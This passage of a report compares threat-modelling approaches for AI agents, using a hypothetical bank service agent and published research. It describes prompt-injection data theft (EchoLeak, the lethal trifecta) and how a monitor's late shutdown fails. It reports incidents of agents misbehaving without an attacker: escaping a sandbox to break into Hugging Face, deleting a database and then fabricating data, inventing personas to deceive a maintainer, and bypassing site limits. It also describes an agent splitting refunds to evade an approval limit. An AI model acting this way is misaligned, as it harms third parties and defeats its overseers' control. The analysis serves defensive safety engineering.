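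*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* also criticises STPA-Sec for considering only safety. The bank can avoid most of that problem by including other kinds of loss, as Leveson and Thomas do when they give sensitive information as an example.

### What STPA has found in AI systems

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts from harm that occurs without an attacker. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send email. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but reveals the reason in its email to the user's colleagues.

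Their version of STPA starts with what each person values. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. A delay in hearing about changes is also a loss, because the other people at the meeting value prompt news. The researchers turn these losses into requirements, and then into rules precise enough for a program to enforce. Under these rules, no email may contain information that is private to someone other than its recipient, and each change to an event must be followed by an email to every participant.

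They tested the rules on a formal model of the agent, using software that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules but found none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and allow useful work, but they did not test a running agent. In practice, the privacy rule works only if the appointment has been correctly labelled as private, and MCP does not require tools to supply such labels.

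*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) did test running agents. One of its three test cases was a medical records assistant that had no safety rules of its own, so the researchers had to write some. They first asked a language model for rules directly and got 50. An automated form of STPA then produced 5,138 candidates. The researchers took a random 4% of these, merged similar ones, sampled again and finished with 38 requirements to add to the 50.

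Baseline agents had the rules only in their instructions. Across the three test cases, they broke code-enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing the rules in program code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed as many tasks as before or more. A blocked agent gets an error message and can try something else, which may explain why some completed more. The experiment is strong evidence for enforcing rules outside the model, but weaker evidence for STPA, because most of the rules in the test cases came from other sources.

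*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for frontier AI. It analyses a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents, that uses its own coding agent internally. The study lists six losses, including the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure, and eight hazards. One hazard is that the company's safeguards no longer match what its newest model can do.

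One of the unsafe commands they found is a shutdown order issued after the agent has already done the damage. The shutdown works, but it comes late because the company's approval procedure is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue. This is a realistic concern, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have described monitoring that reviews an agent's session after it has finished.

Carlucci and colleagues compare their approach with the usual AI safety practice of testing the model itself. The comparison is fair in one respect, because testing a model would not reveal a slow approval procedure. But they argue from the nature of the findings and did not run both approaches on a real company. They also say that they have not confirmed any of the hazards in practice. None of these three studies applied STRIDE or a catalogue of attacks to the same system, so they do not show whether STPA finds more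 than those methods would.

### The two agents that stop checking

STPA gets closer to identifying behaviour (c), in which the two agents come to approve each other's work without checking, than the methods that start from capabilities, design or attackers. At the third step, the team would note that the reviewing agent might return no correction when a refund is wrong. When the team looked for reasons, Leveson and Thomas's guidance would prompt it to consider that a way of making decisions may become inadequate over time, and that a controller may have false beliefs about other controllers. Together, these prompts lead to something very like (c), where each agent relies on the other to check.

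A team that had never heard of (c) could find it this way, but only by combining two prompts from a long list. The team might also record the result as a possible cause of a single bad refund, and never consider that the problem could build up over months.

Carlucci and colleagues' second method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), addresses such changes directly. It looks for ways in which ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause an accident even if every safeguard works as intended. In one pattern they identified, a company loosens several safeguards over the same few months. Staff grant exceptions, remove alarms that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the workload grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce safety. In another pattern, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation along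 with its code and ends up confirming the explanation instead of judging the code.

The second pattern suggests a control: the bank could show the reviewing agent the claim before the service agent's reasons for paying. The bank could also put a deliberately wrong refund in the queue every week and count how often the reviewing agent sends it back. Both ideas assume that AI reviewers lapse in roughly the same way as human reviewers, which is plausible, but FRAM cannot establish it. FRAM normally treats people as variable and technology as steady, but Carlucci and colleagues had to treat AI agents as variable too.

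### Threat models for the AI model itself

Companies that train AI models also use harm-first threat models, but for the model rather than a particular product. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a chapter on safety and security. According to its chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code is voluntary, and the chapter gives providers of the most advanced models one way to meet their AI Act obligations. These obligations concern "systemic risk", which means harm on a large scale.

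CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Providers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the next stage as a cycle in which the provider analyses each risk, decides whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, adds safeguards and starts again.

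When looking for the sources of a risk, providers must examine the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. A capability here is an ability of the model, not of the product. A propensity is something the model tends to do, such as making up facts. An affordance is something the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as using tools, so it is the Code's closest equivalent to a product capability. In the Code's terms, a bank that gives its agent a refund tool changes the model's affordances but not its capabilities.

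The distinction between ability and propensity is useful for (a). Any model good enough to handle claims can work out that three refunds of £200 make £600. The bank needs to know whether the model tends to use that fact to get round a limit. A provider could test for this and share the results with its customers, and the bank could use them when writing its loss scenarios. But a £600 refund is far too small to be a systemic risk. A provider could assess all four specified risks thoroughly without learning anything about refunds, so the bank would still need its own analysis.

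AI companies' own documents of this kind are called frontier safety frameworks, and they set out how a developer will assess and guard against catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. A California law, SB 53, now requires these developers to publish one. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which reached version 3.0 in February 2026. In these frameworks, as in the Code, a "capability" is something a model can do. The frameworks are harm-first because the developer starts with a harm and then assesses whether a model can contribute to it, but they are much less closely tied to any product than the bank's list of losses.

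Carlucci and colleagues combined Anthropic's policy, those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company reports and the relevant laws into a description of one typical developer, so their findings are not specific to Anthropic's policy. They found that the documents cover monitoring, access controls and code review in fair detail, but give much less detail about who is responsible for what. For example, the documents name someone who can expand the use of a model before an audit, but no one who can reduce it.

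The companies may well have given somebody that job without announcing it, but the omission makes the frameworks hard to assess as threat models. They describe harms and safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell from them how the control structure connects a warning to a person with the power to act on it.

### Whether anyone can list the losses

A team that starts from losses will not find harms that are missing from its list. Suppose the service agent pays articulate customers within a day and makes everyone else wait weeks. The bank still pays only what it authorised, no private information leaks, and every customer eventually gets their money. Many people would call this harmful, but it falls under none of the bank's three losses.

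Leveson and Thomas reply that the list of hazards is provisional. If the team finds an unsafe command that doesn't lead to any hazard on the list, it may have missed one and should add it. This helps only if somebody recognises the command as unsafe without a loss to compare it with.

A better remedy is to consider more people at the start. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried this on a simple application that recommends walking trails. With help from a language model, they listed 20 groups with a stake in it, including local businesses and trail management organisations, and derived 145 losses from what each group valued. They say they would not otherwise have anticipated the hazard of the application sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. The same exercise at the bank would probably uncover the unequal waiting times,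 because customers value fair treatment.

It is also easier to foresee a loss than to foresee how it will happen. The bank could have named unauthorised payments as a loss decades before it had an AI agent, but it could hardly have predicted that an agent would split a refund.

### The work involved, and whether others can reuse it

Hong and colleagues acknowledge in their trail study that STPA is too slow for most software teams and that developers often lack the training for it. Leveson and Thomas report that it has cost much less than older methods of hazard analysis. Those methods are also laborious, though, whereas looking up a capability in a FINOS catalog takes minutes.

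Language models can do much of the writing, but people still have to decide which hazards and requirements matter. For the trail application, a model produced 1,159 hazards from the 145 losses in a few minutes for less than $2. The researchers merged these into 50, still at least five times what Leveson and Thomas recommend, and designed safeguards for three. The medical assistant's 5,138 candidate requirements were also too many, so the researchers discarded most of them at random. That was reasonable for an experiment, but a hospital could hardly do the same.

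The output seems good enough to use. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a human expert judged a model's answers mostly correct and useful, but this doesn't show how much the model leaves out.

The tools bring hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that perform STPA. The hazards it identifies include a report emailed with unresolved errors and an analysis steered by a tampered description of the system. At the bank, someone who could edit the description of the refund process might be able to keep a threat out of the threat model.

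Reuse is a harder problem because an STPA analysis, unlike a catalog entry, depends on the analyst and on who has authority over whom in one organisation. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which record people's judgements so that others can check them.

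The resulting constraints are easier to share than the analysis behind them. Any bank whose agent pays refunds probably needs a limit on the total refunded per claim. If a control catalog included that limit, other banks could adopt it without repeating the analysis. Singapore's ARC framework already provides a reusable list of hazard categories.

### Whether engineers can test the result

An engineer cannot test a requirement as vague as "the bank must not lose money", and much of the research on AI agents has the same problem. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of tests for the security and safety of agents. They found that 61% stated no requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", but did not define the word.

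The objection is stronger for threat models of AI models than for STPA. According to Carlucci and colleagues, neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight. Their analysis suggests that a company can make the concept more concrete by measuring the time between an alert and a person's intervention, and comparing it with how quickly its agents act.

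For agents with a narrow job, engineers can often go further and enforce the requirements. Hong and colleagues examined three test cases whose rules were specific enough to check. Program code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%), nearly always through simple measures such as a check before a tool runs. The others needed judgement. For example, one rule allowed an agent to offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asked for it, which requires deciding what counts as asking.

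One of their examples of a typical business rule is "refunds above $50 require approval". A program can easily enforce this, but the rule doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each refund or to the total on a claim. If the programmer assumes it means each refund, the code will pass every test, and an agent can still pay a large claim in small parts without approval.

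## Whether lists of single capabilities catch dangerous combinations

An agent can get round an approval limit by splitting a payment into parts, using a single capability several times. Other failures need several capabilities, each harmless alone. Critics of capability-first modelling doubt that a list can deal with either case, because a team that asks what could go wrong with each entry may never ask what happens when capabilities are repeated or combined. Doshi and colleagues argue more generally that an agent's risks come less from single tool calls than from the way tools, data and context combine. Supporters reply that a team can link one threat to several capabilities, and that a few short rules cover the worst combinations.

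### The arithmetic

FINOS has a separate catalog for systems of several agents, still in development, that lists 25 capabilities and 32 threats. A list of n capabilities has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples and 2ⁿ subsets. For 25 capabilities, that is 300 pairs, 2,300 triples and 33,554,432 subsets. At ten minutes each, a team would need 50 hours to review the pairs and another 383 hours for the triples. Reviewing every subset would take more than a year, even at one second each.

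*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that a system can be unsafe even if every part of it is safe. Its model consists of capabilities and rules, such as "anything that has u₁ and u₂ can also get f". The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the set can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears, and the set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. Suppose f is forbidden and the rule above is the only one. Then {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe, but {u₁, u₂} is not. This example is the whole proof, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have for decades studied privileges that become dangerous when combined.

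Under the same model, a team only needs to find the smallest unsafe sets, because any set that contains an unsafe set is also unsafe. Forbidding one combination of three capabilities rules out about 4.2 million of the 33 million subsets, or one in eight. This assumes that adding a capability never makes a system safer, which isn't true of the FINOS list, because it counts safeguards such as human review as capabilities.

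Spera also claims that deciding whether a given set is one of the smallest unsafe sets is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is likely to exist. This appears to be a mistake, since the paper's own fast algorithm can settle the question by computing the closure of the set, and then the closure again with each member left out in turn. The difficulty is instead the number of such sets, which can reach 5,200,300 for 25 capabilities. Somebody also has to write the rules first, and a rule that two capabilities together produce something forbidden is what threat modelling was supposed to uncover.

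In 900 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks, Spera found that 42.6% contained a step that depended on two or more capabilities jointly. This is good evidence that such dependencies are common, but it doesn't show how many are dangerous. (Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method.)

A narrow agent has few enough combinations of capabilities for a team to check them all. Leaving aside its notes, the bank's service agent has five capabilities: reading records, reading email, searching the web, sending email and issuing refunds. These make 26 groups of two or more. A team could go through all 26 in an afternoon, and would find the leak in behaviour (b) when it reached the group of reading email, reading records and sending email. The number of combinations is a much bigger problem for people writing a catalog, because they don't know which capabilities their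 readers will combine.

But none of the 26 groups contains behaviour (a), the £600 claim paid as three refunds of £200. A group records only whether the agent can issue refunds, so it is the same after one refund as after three. Spera's model has the same limitation, because once the system has a capability, it stays available however often the system uses it. To include order and repetition, the team would have to list sequences. Five capabilities make 125 sequences of three actions and 9,765,625 sequences of ten, and an agent may take far more than ten actions. A list of sequences would still leave out the amounts, so it would not distinguish three refunds of £200 from three harmless refunds of £10.

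### How telephone engineers dealt with it

The telephone industry had a version of this problem decades before AI agents. According to Zave's *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), computer-controlled switches made optional features possible in the 1960s. Developers usually built and tested each feature separately, then found that one feature could change how another behaved, which they called feature interaction.

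Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature interaction*, describe a customer who has call waiting, which announces a second call, and also forwards calls when the line is busy. When a second call comes in, the network cannot do both. In a subtler case, Alice has barred calls from her phone to Carol, and Bob forwards his calls to Carol when he is busy. If Alice calls Bob while he is busy, either she reaches Carol despite the bar or Bob's forwarding fails.

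In one of Zave's examples, an email address leaks without an attacker. Bob corresponds with Alice through a remailer, a service that hides his address. He goes on holiday and switches on an automatic reply. When Alice writes to his anonymous address, the remailer forwards her message to him. The automatic reply then goes straight to her from his real address, even though both features have worked as their developers intended.

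Interactions between telephone features were common. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) examined eight ordinary features and found 37 interactions across 20 of the 28 possible pairs. Interactions also occurred among three features, the subject of *Mechanism for 3-way Feature Interactions Occurrence and a Detection System* (Kawauchi and Ohta, 2003). Telephone features interact so much because they all modify the same call. Any of an agent's tools can likewise influence how the agent uses any other, even though the tools look more independent, because the model reads the output of all of them.

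Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993), in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, divided the remedies into avoidance, detection and resolution, and considered all of them partial.

Griffeth reports that the network usually avoided a conflict between two features by disabling one while the other was active. Some researchers, including Zave's group at AT&T, worked on architectures that allowed features to combine only in safe arrangements.

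Many teams began detection with a quick filter that removed unlikely combinations, leaving more time for the rest. Some then used formal methods. If feature F₁ guarantees property φ₁ and feature F₂ guarantees φ₂, software can check whether both properties still hold when the features run together. There were usually too many possible states to check, so most teams examined only a selection.

Researchers tried to resolve conflicts between features with a feature manager, a program in the live network that watched calls and intervened when a conflict occurred. Some feature managers relied on a table of every pair of features, which somebody had to extend whenever a company launched a new feature. Others needed no table but had less information to base a decision on, and many systems simply ended the call.

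After a decade of this work, Calder and colleagues concluded that researchers understood the problem much better but had mostly tested their methods on interactions they already knew about. They also reported that as the market opened to competitors, companies would keep the details of their services private, and only run-time methods would work across different suppliers. A bank that connects its agent to other companies' tools through MCP is in a similar position.

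Ending a call was acceptable because little is lost when a call ends. The bank can do even better by holding a doubtful refund until a member of staff has looked at it. The customer waits a little longer, but the bank wanted staff to review a £600 claim anyway. However, the bank cannot avoid the problem by banning combinations. Zave emphasises that many feature interactions are useful, and the bank's agent would be worthless if it couldn't read a claim, look up the customer and pay.

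### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Gemara allows a threat to link to several capabilities, and the threat in its container example links to three. But OpenSSF's instructions are to identify threats "for each capability", with no step for considering capabilities in groups. The format can record a dangerous combination once somebody has noticed it, and short rules about known combinations can help people notice them.

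The best-known rule comes from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that if an agent combines three features, an attacker can easily trick it into finding private data and sending it to him. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is partly based on this warning and sets a limit for developers. As long as nobody has a dependable way to recognise and block prompt injection, an agent may have "no more than two of the following three properties within a session". The two lists are nearly the same:

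| Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | The bank's service agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Exposure to untrusted content" | A: "An agent can process untrustworthy inputs" | Reads web pages and email from anyone |
| "Access to your private data" | B: "An agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data" | Reads customer records and uses the payment system |
| The ability to "externally communicate" in a way that could be used to steal the data | C: "An agent can change state or communicate externally" | Sends email and search queries, and pays refunds |

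The trifecta concerns data theft. The Rule of Two is broader, because "change state" includes actions such as paying a refund on an attacker's instructions. Meta makes an exception to the rule for agents that need all three properties without starting a new session, which would give the model a fresh context. It says these agents should not operate autonomously and need supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

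EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real example of the trifecta. Willison explained in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025) that an attacker could insert instructions that made Copilot look up private data and put it in a link to the attacker's server. An email was enough to deliver the attack, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Researchers at Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

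An office assistant has good reasons to read email, search documents and display links. A capability list for Copilot could have included all three without anyone realising that a link can send data out. Under Willison's stricter test, a tool can carry stolen information if it can load an image from the web or even offer a link for someone to click. Applying this short test therefore takes some knowledge of how data escapes.

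The trifecta would be even harder to spot in a list of tools than in a list of capabilities, because a single tool can have all three features. Willison gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which could read public comments from strangers, open private code and publish changes.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of attack since April 2023. The suppliers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. This is good evidence that removing one of the three features works. Willison wrote the rule after two years of published attacks, so it helps a team recognise a known combination but gives it no way to find a new one.

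### Applying the Rule of Two to the bank

The service agent has all three properties, so the bank has to restrict at least one. It cannot give up A, because a customer-service agent must read email from strangers. It cannot give up B either, because the agent needs it to look up and pay claims. The bank therefore has to restrict C.

For email, the bank can follow one of Meta's examples, in which an assistant writes only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. "Trusted" has to mean the customer whose record the agent is using, since an attacker may also have an account at the bank. In another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant may not visit web addresses it has constructed itself. The same restriction would stop the service agent from hiding a record in the address of an attacker's page. Together, these measures would prevent most forms of (b).

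Refunds are harder. If staff approve every refund, they will probably notice three payments on one claim, but the agent will save them much less work. If the bank decides that the £200 limit is a reliable means of validation, it can claim to satisfy the rule, but the agent can still split the £600. Meta did not write the rule for this case, and lists agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule doesn't solve.

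The words "within a session" also leave a gap, because both of the bank's agents keep notes. An instruction hidden in Monday's email may be in the notes that the agent reads on Tuesday, in a new session with access to records and refunds but no incoming email. The bank should treat notes as untrustworthy input unless something has checked them. It also can't comply by splitting the three properties between two agents. In Spera's model, a group of agents is unsafe if their pooled capabilities contain an unsafe set, so the bank should apply the rule to agents that exchange messages as if they were one agent.

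### Combinations in ARC and FINOS

In Singapore's ARC framework, which attaches risks to an agent's capabilities, Khoo and colleagues say that some risk will remain after a team has applied the recommended controls. One common kind is "combinatorial risks which arise from the interaction of two or more capabilities". They consider these risks intrinsically hard to identify because they depend so much on the particular system.

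The paper is right that a general framework cannot list the risks from combined capabilities for everyone, but it could have told teams to look for them. Its more complex example, the Vibe Coder, has seven capabilities, which make 21 pairs and 35 triples. A team that already has to assess 48 risks for this system could reasonably examine 21 pairs as well.

FINOS has gone further and listed combination as a threat in its own right. Entry TH27 in the multi-agent catalog, *Authorization bypass and tool-chain privilege escalation*, includes agents that "chain individually authorized calls into unauthorized outcomes". It also includes agents that get around segregation of duties, which prevents any one party from completing a sensitive task alone.

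This describes (a) very well. The bank authorised the agent to make each £200 refund, but not to pay £600 without staff, and the limit was meant to divide the decision between the agent and staff. The entry also doesn't require an attacker. The neighbouring entry, TH28, covers tools used in a dangerous order, but it begins with "crafted inputs" from someone who wants to manipulate the agent.

TH27 is therefore good evidence that capability catalogs can express combinations. It is less helpful for finding one, because it doesn't specify which calls could add up to which outcome. FINOS links it to the environment in which agents run, the safeguards on MCP requests and *Built-in trusted tools*, a general set of tools that includes web search. These links would apply to almost any agent built to the same design. A bank's team that read TH27 would still have to decide which outcomes are unauthorised.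 A careful team would probably then find (a), but more by thinking about outcomes than about capabilities.

One of the controls that FINOS links to TH27 checks the agent's choice of tool, cleans the values it sends and restricts the order of calls. Checking values would not help with (a), because £200 is a permitted amount each time. Restricting the order of calls would help if the bank required approval for a second refund on the same claim, but the bank would have to think of that rule itself.

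### Attack chains, outcome limits and run-time checks

A team that starts from attackers doesn't have to consider 33 million subsets, because it chooses a goal, such as stealing customer records, and looks only for sequences of capabilities that achieve it. A sequence also records order, unlike a set, and this can justify a more lenient rule. Meta, for instance, lets an agent browse the web and then use internal systems in the same session, provided that it permanently loses its ability to communicate when it switches. An injected instruction could still make the agent read private data, but the agent could not send the data anywhere. The drawback of starting from attackers is that the team misses combinations that serve no attacker's goal, such as (a).

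With an outcome limit, such as the cap on total refunds per claim, the bank does not have to list combinations, but it does have to state the outcome in advance and measure it correctly. Zave notes that a combination of features is clearly bad if it violates a well-established general principle, but that telephony has few such principles. Banks have more of them, because they can count money and know who owns each account. They can still count the wrong thing, since a cap on each claim would not stop a customer from turning one purchase into three claims.

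The right safeguard depends on what makes the combination dangerous:

| Source of the danger | Example at the bank | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Which capabilities the agent has | It can read strangers' email, open records and write to anyone | A short rule, checked before launch and whenever the tools change |
| The order of its actions | It pays a refund before it checks the reviewing agent's correction | A run-time check on the sequence |
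| The data it is handling | It emails one customer's record to another | A run-time check on where the data goes |
| How often or how much | It pays £600 in three parts | A limit on the total |

A short rule takes the least effort of these safeguards, and the bank should use one where it can, but it works only when the presence of certain capabilities is itself the problem. It cannot distinguish sending a customer his own record from sending him somebody else's, because the agent uses the same capabilities in the same order for both.

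For such cases, Doshi and colleagues propose a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. Developers would write rules that sort actions into four kinds: those to block, those the agent must take, those it may take without asking, and those a person must confirm. Few actions should need confirmation, because people who receive too many requests get used to approving them. At the bank, the program could block an email that contains another customer's data, let routine replies through, and require staff to confirm a second refund on a claim.

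The program needs information about each tool to make these decisions, so Doshi and colleagues would require MCP tools to declare what they can do, whether their data is confidential and whether their output is trustworthy. These declarations correspond closely to the three parts of the trifecta, so the same program could warn a developer when a new tool completes it. That would partly solve the problem that a capability list goes out of date whenever somebody connects a tool. It would depend on honest declarations, though, and Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies use only trusted suppliers or require somebody to certify the declarations first.

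## Whether each approach covers an agent that misbehaves without an attacker

The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two are mainly about stopping outsiders from misusing an agent. An agent can also do damage without anyone trying to misuse it, and people disagree about whether a threat model should cover that.

One argument for leaving out agents that misbehave without an attacker is that a team can use an attacker's goal to work out what he will try next and where to stop him. It can't do this with mistakes, and companies already have testers to find those. The argument for including them is that the customer loses the same money either way. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that threat lists organised by type "systematically misclassify" failures that have no outside adversary. The survey's own scheme records the attacker's position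 for each threat, and lists it as "None" for these failures.

Threat models without an attacker already exist. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report covers only threats that come largely from a model's own actions, and excludes those in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. It is less clear whether such threat models can be specific enough to help a bank choose its safeguards.

### FINOS's entry for unintended actions

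FINOS's generative AI catalog covers misbehaviour with and without an attacker in a single entry, TH06, *Unintended Action by a Model-Based Agent*. It describes an agent that has authority to use tools and does something harmful, incorrect or contrary to the user's true intent. The agent may have misread an ambiguous prompt, or an adversary may have manipulated it.

These two causes leave out an agent that understands its instructions but goes beyond them to finish the job. In behaviour (a), the bank's service agent pays a £600 claim as three refunds of £200, though it hasn't misread the claim and nobody has manipulated it. The omission affects the choice of controls, because clearer prompts help with misreading and filters on incoming text help with manipulation, but neither would do much about (a) unless somebody had already thought of that behaviour.

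The user's intent is also a poor test for a service that deals with the public. The customer who emails the claim is arguably the agent's user, and he gets what he wanted even though the agent has acted against the bank's intent.

FINOS links TH06 to Generate Content and not to Plugin Integrations, the catalog's entry for tools. The link has a technical basis, because a model calls a tool by producing text that other software then acts on. But it obscures the fact that an agent is dangerous because it can act through its tools. A chatbot without tools inherits the threat although it cannot act, and the bank could give its agent a tool for closing accounts without changing this part of its threat list.

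The entry's two controls are output filtering and least privilege for tools. The stated purpose of least privilege is to limit the damage if someone has "coerced" the agent or exploited a flaw in a tool. That wording refers to an attacker, but the restriction works equally well without one. An output filter would probably let through an order to refund £200 to a genuine customer. Neither control makes the agent stop and ask a person.

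FINOS also maps TH06 to four other frameworks. Three of the matches are risks that can arise without an attacker: "Model Overreach / Expanded Use" in FINOS's own AI governance framework, "Rogue Actions" in Google's Secure AI Framework, and OWASP's "Excessive Agency". The match in MITRE's ATLAS is "LLM Prompt Crafting". The entries available for matching in ATLAS are all things an attacker does, so the half of TH06 that has no attacker has no match there. In an earlier copy of the entry, FINOS gave all four mappings a strength of 0, so perhaps nobody had yet judged how well they fit.

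### Four incidents

There are now enough public incidents of agents doing unintended things to test the approaches on real cases, which is fairer than testing them on an invented bank. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

Replit sells a programming agent that builds software from a customer's description. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin had been working with it for nine days on an app that used a database of executive contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but the agent could still write to the live database and deleted it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin he could not restore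 the data, but he restored it by hand. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) adds that the agent fabricated data to cover up the error. The summary in the OECD record is AI-generated and calls the loss permanent, so it is a weak source for the details.

No account of the deletion mentions an outsider steering the agent. According to Tom's Hardware, when asked why it had deleted the data, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Shostack's warning about models' explanations of their own mistakes applies to this answer. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible."

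The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was far more serious. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards switched off. The agents worked in a sandbox, where they could install software through an internal service but had no direct access to the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out through that service and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their test. They then broke into part of its production systems, accessed some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

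OpenAI calls this an unintended byproduct of the agents' attempts to solve the test, and reports no outsider directing them. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and OpenAI considers these unsolved tasks a major reason why the agents began to probe the sandbox.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also set agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI let the agents use the open internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

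In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several people to pressure a maintainer, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed.

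Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company's model, Claude, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on its own tool for fetching pages. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

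*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes two cases of misbehaviour and mentions no outsider in either. In the first, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. In the second, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submitting them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

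These incidents show that agents can do harm without an attacker, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. OpenAI and AISI had both asked their agents to hack something and had removed the usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its released programming agent could cut the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. A bank can probably learn more from the incidents involving Replit's customer and Claude's web forms, because those agents were doing ordinary work.

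### What each approach had listed beforehand

An approach could have helped only if it included an entry for the threat before the incident, specific enough for somebody to choose a control and test it. None of the organisations involved compared the approaches, so the verdicts in the table are this report's judgements.

| Approach | What existed beforehand | Specific enough to choose and test a control? |
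|---|---|---|
| Capability-first | TH06, in FINOS's catalog by December 2025 and so perhaps too late for Replit | No, because it fits every incident equally well |
| Design-first | Accidental deletion and elevation of privilege, both in Kohnfelder and Garg's article of 1999 | Yes for Replit and OpenAI's sandbox, but not for harm to people outside the system |
| Attacker-first | ATT&CK's techniques for breaking into a network and spreading through it | Yes for Hugging Face as the victim, but not for the false police tip |
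| Harm-first | AI companies' frameworks for catastrophic risks | No, although an organisation's own hazard analysis could have been |

OWASP's lists, which mix the starting points, also had headings that fit an agent misbehaving without an attacker. The 2025 list included excessive agency, and OWASP published the entry on rogue agents before the incidents of 2026.

Capability-first modelling can do much better than TH06. OpenSSF's guide starts from the idea that a function built for one purpose may also serve another, and AISI's explanation of its own incident fits that idea almost exactly. AISI had granted internet access for downloading tools and did not anticipate that an agent would direct it at real people. Listing "can contact anyone on the internet" as a capability would have led to the question of who the agent might contact. Listing "can submit forms on live websites" would have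 led to a similar question for Anthropic. An engineer can test the resulting control by having the agent try to reach a site that isn't on an approved list.

The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to cover by starting from product capabilities. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, mentions OpenAI's statement that earlier models had stopped when they met the same obstacle in the sandbox. The product capabilities were presumably much the same for both generations of model, so a list of them would not have changed much. The change was in the models, which had become better at breaking out or more persistent.

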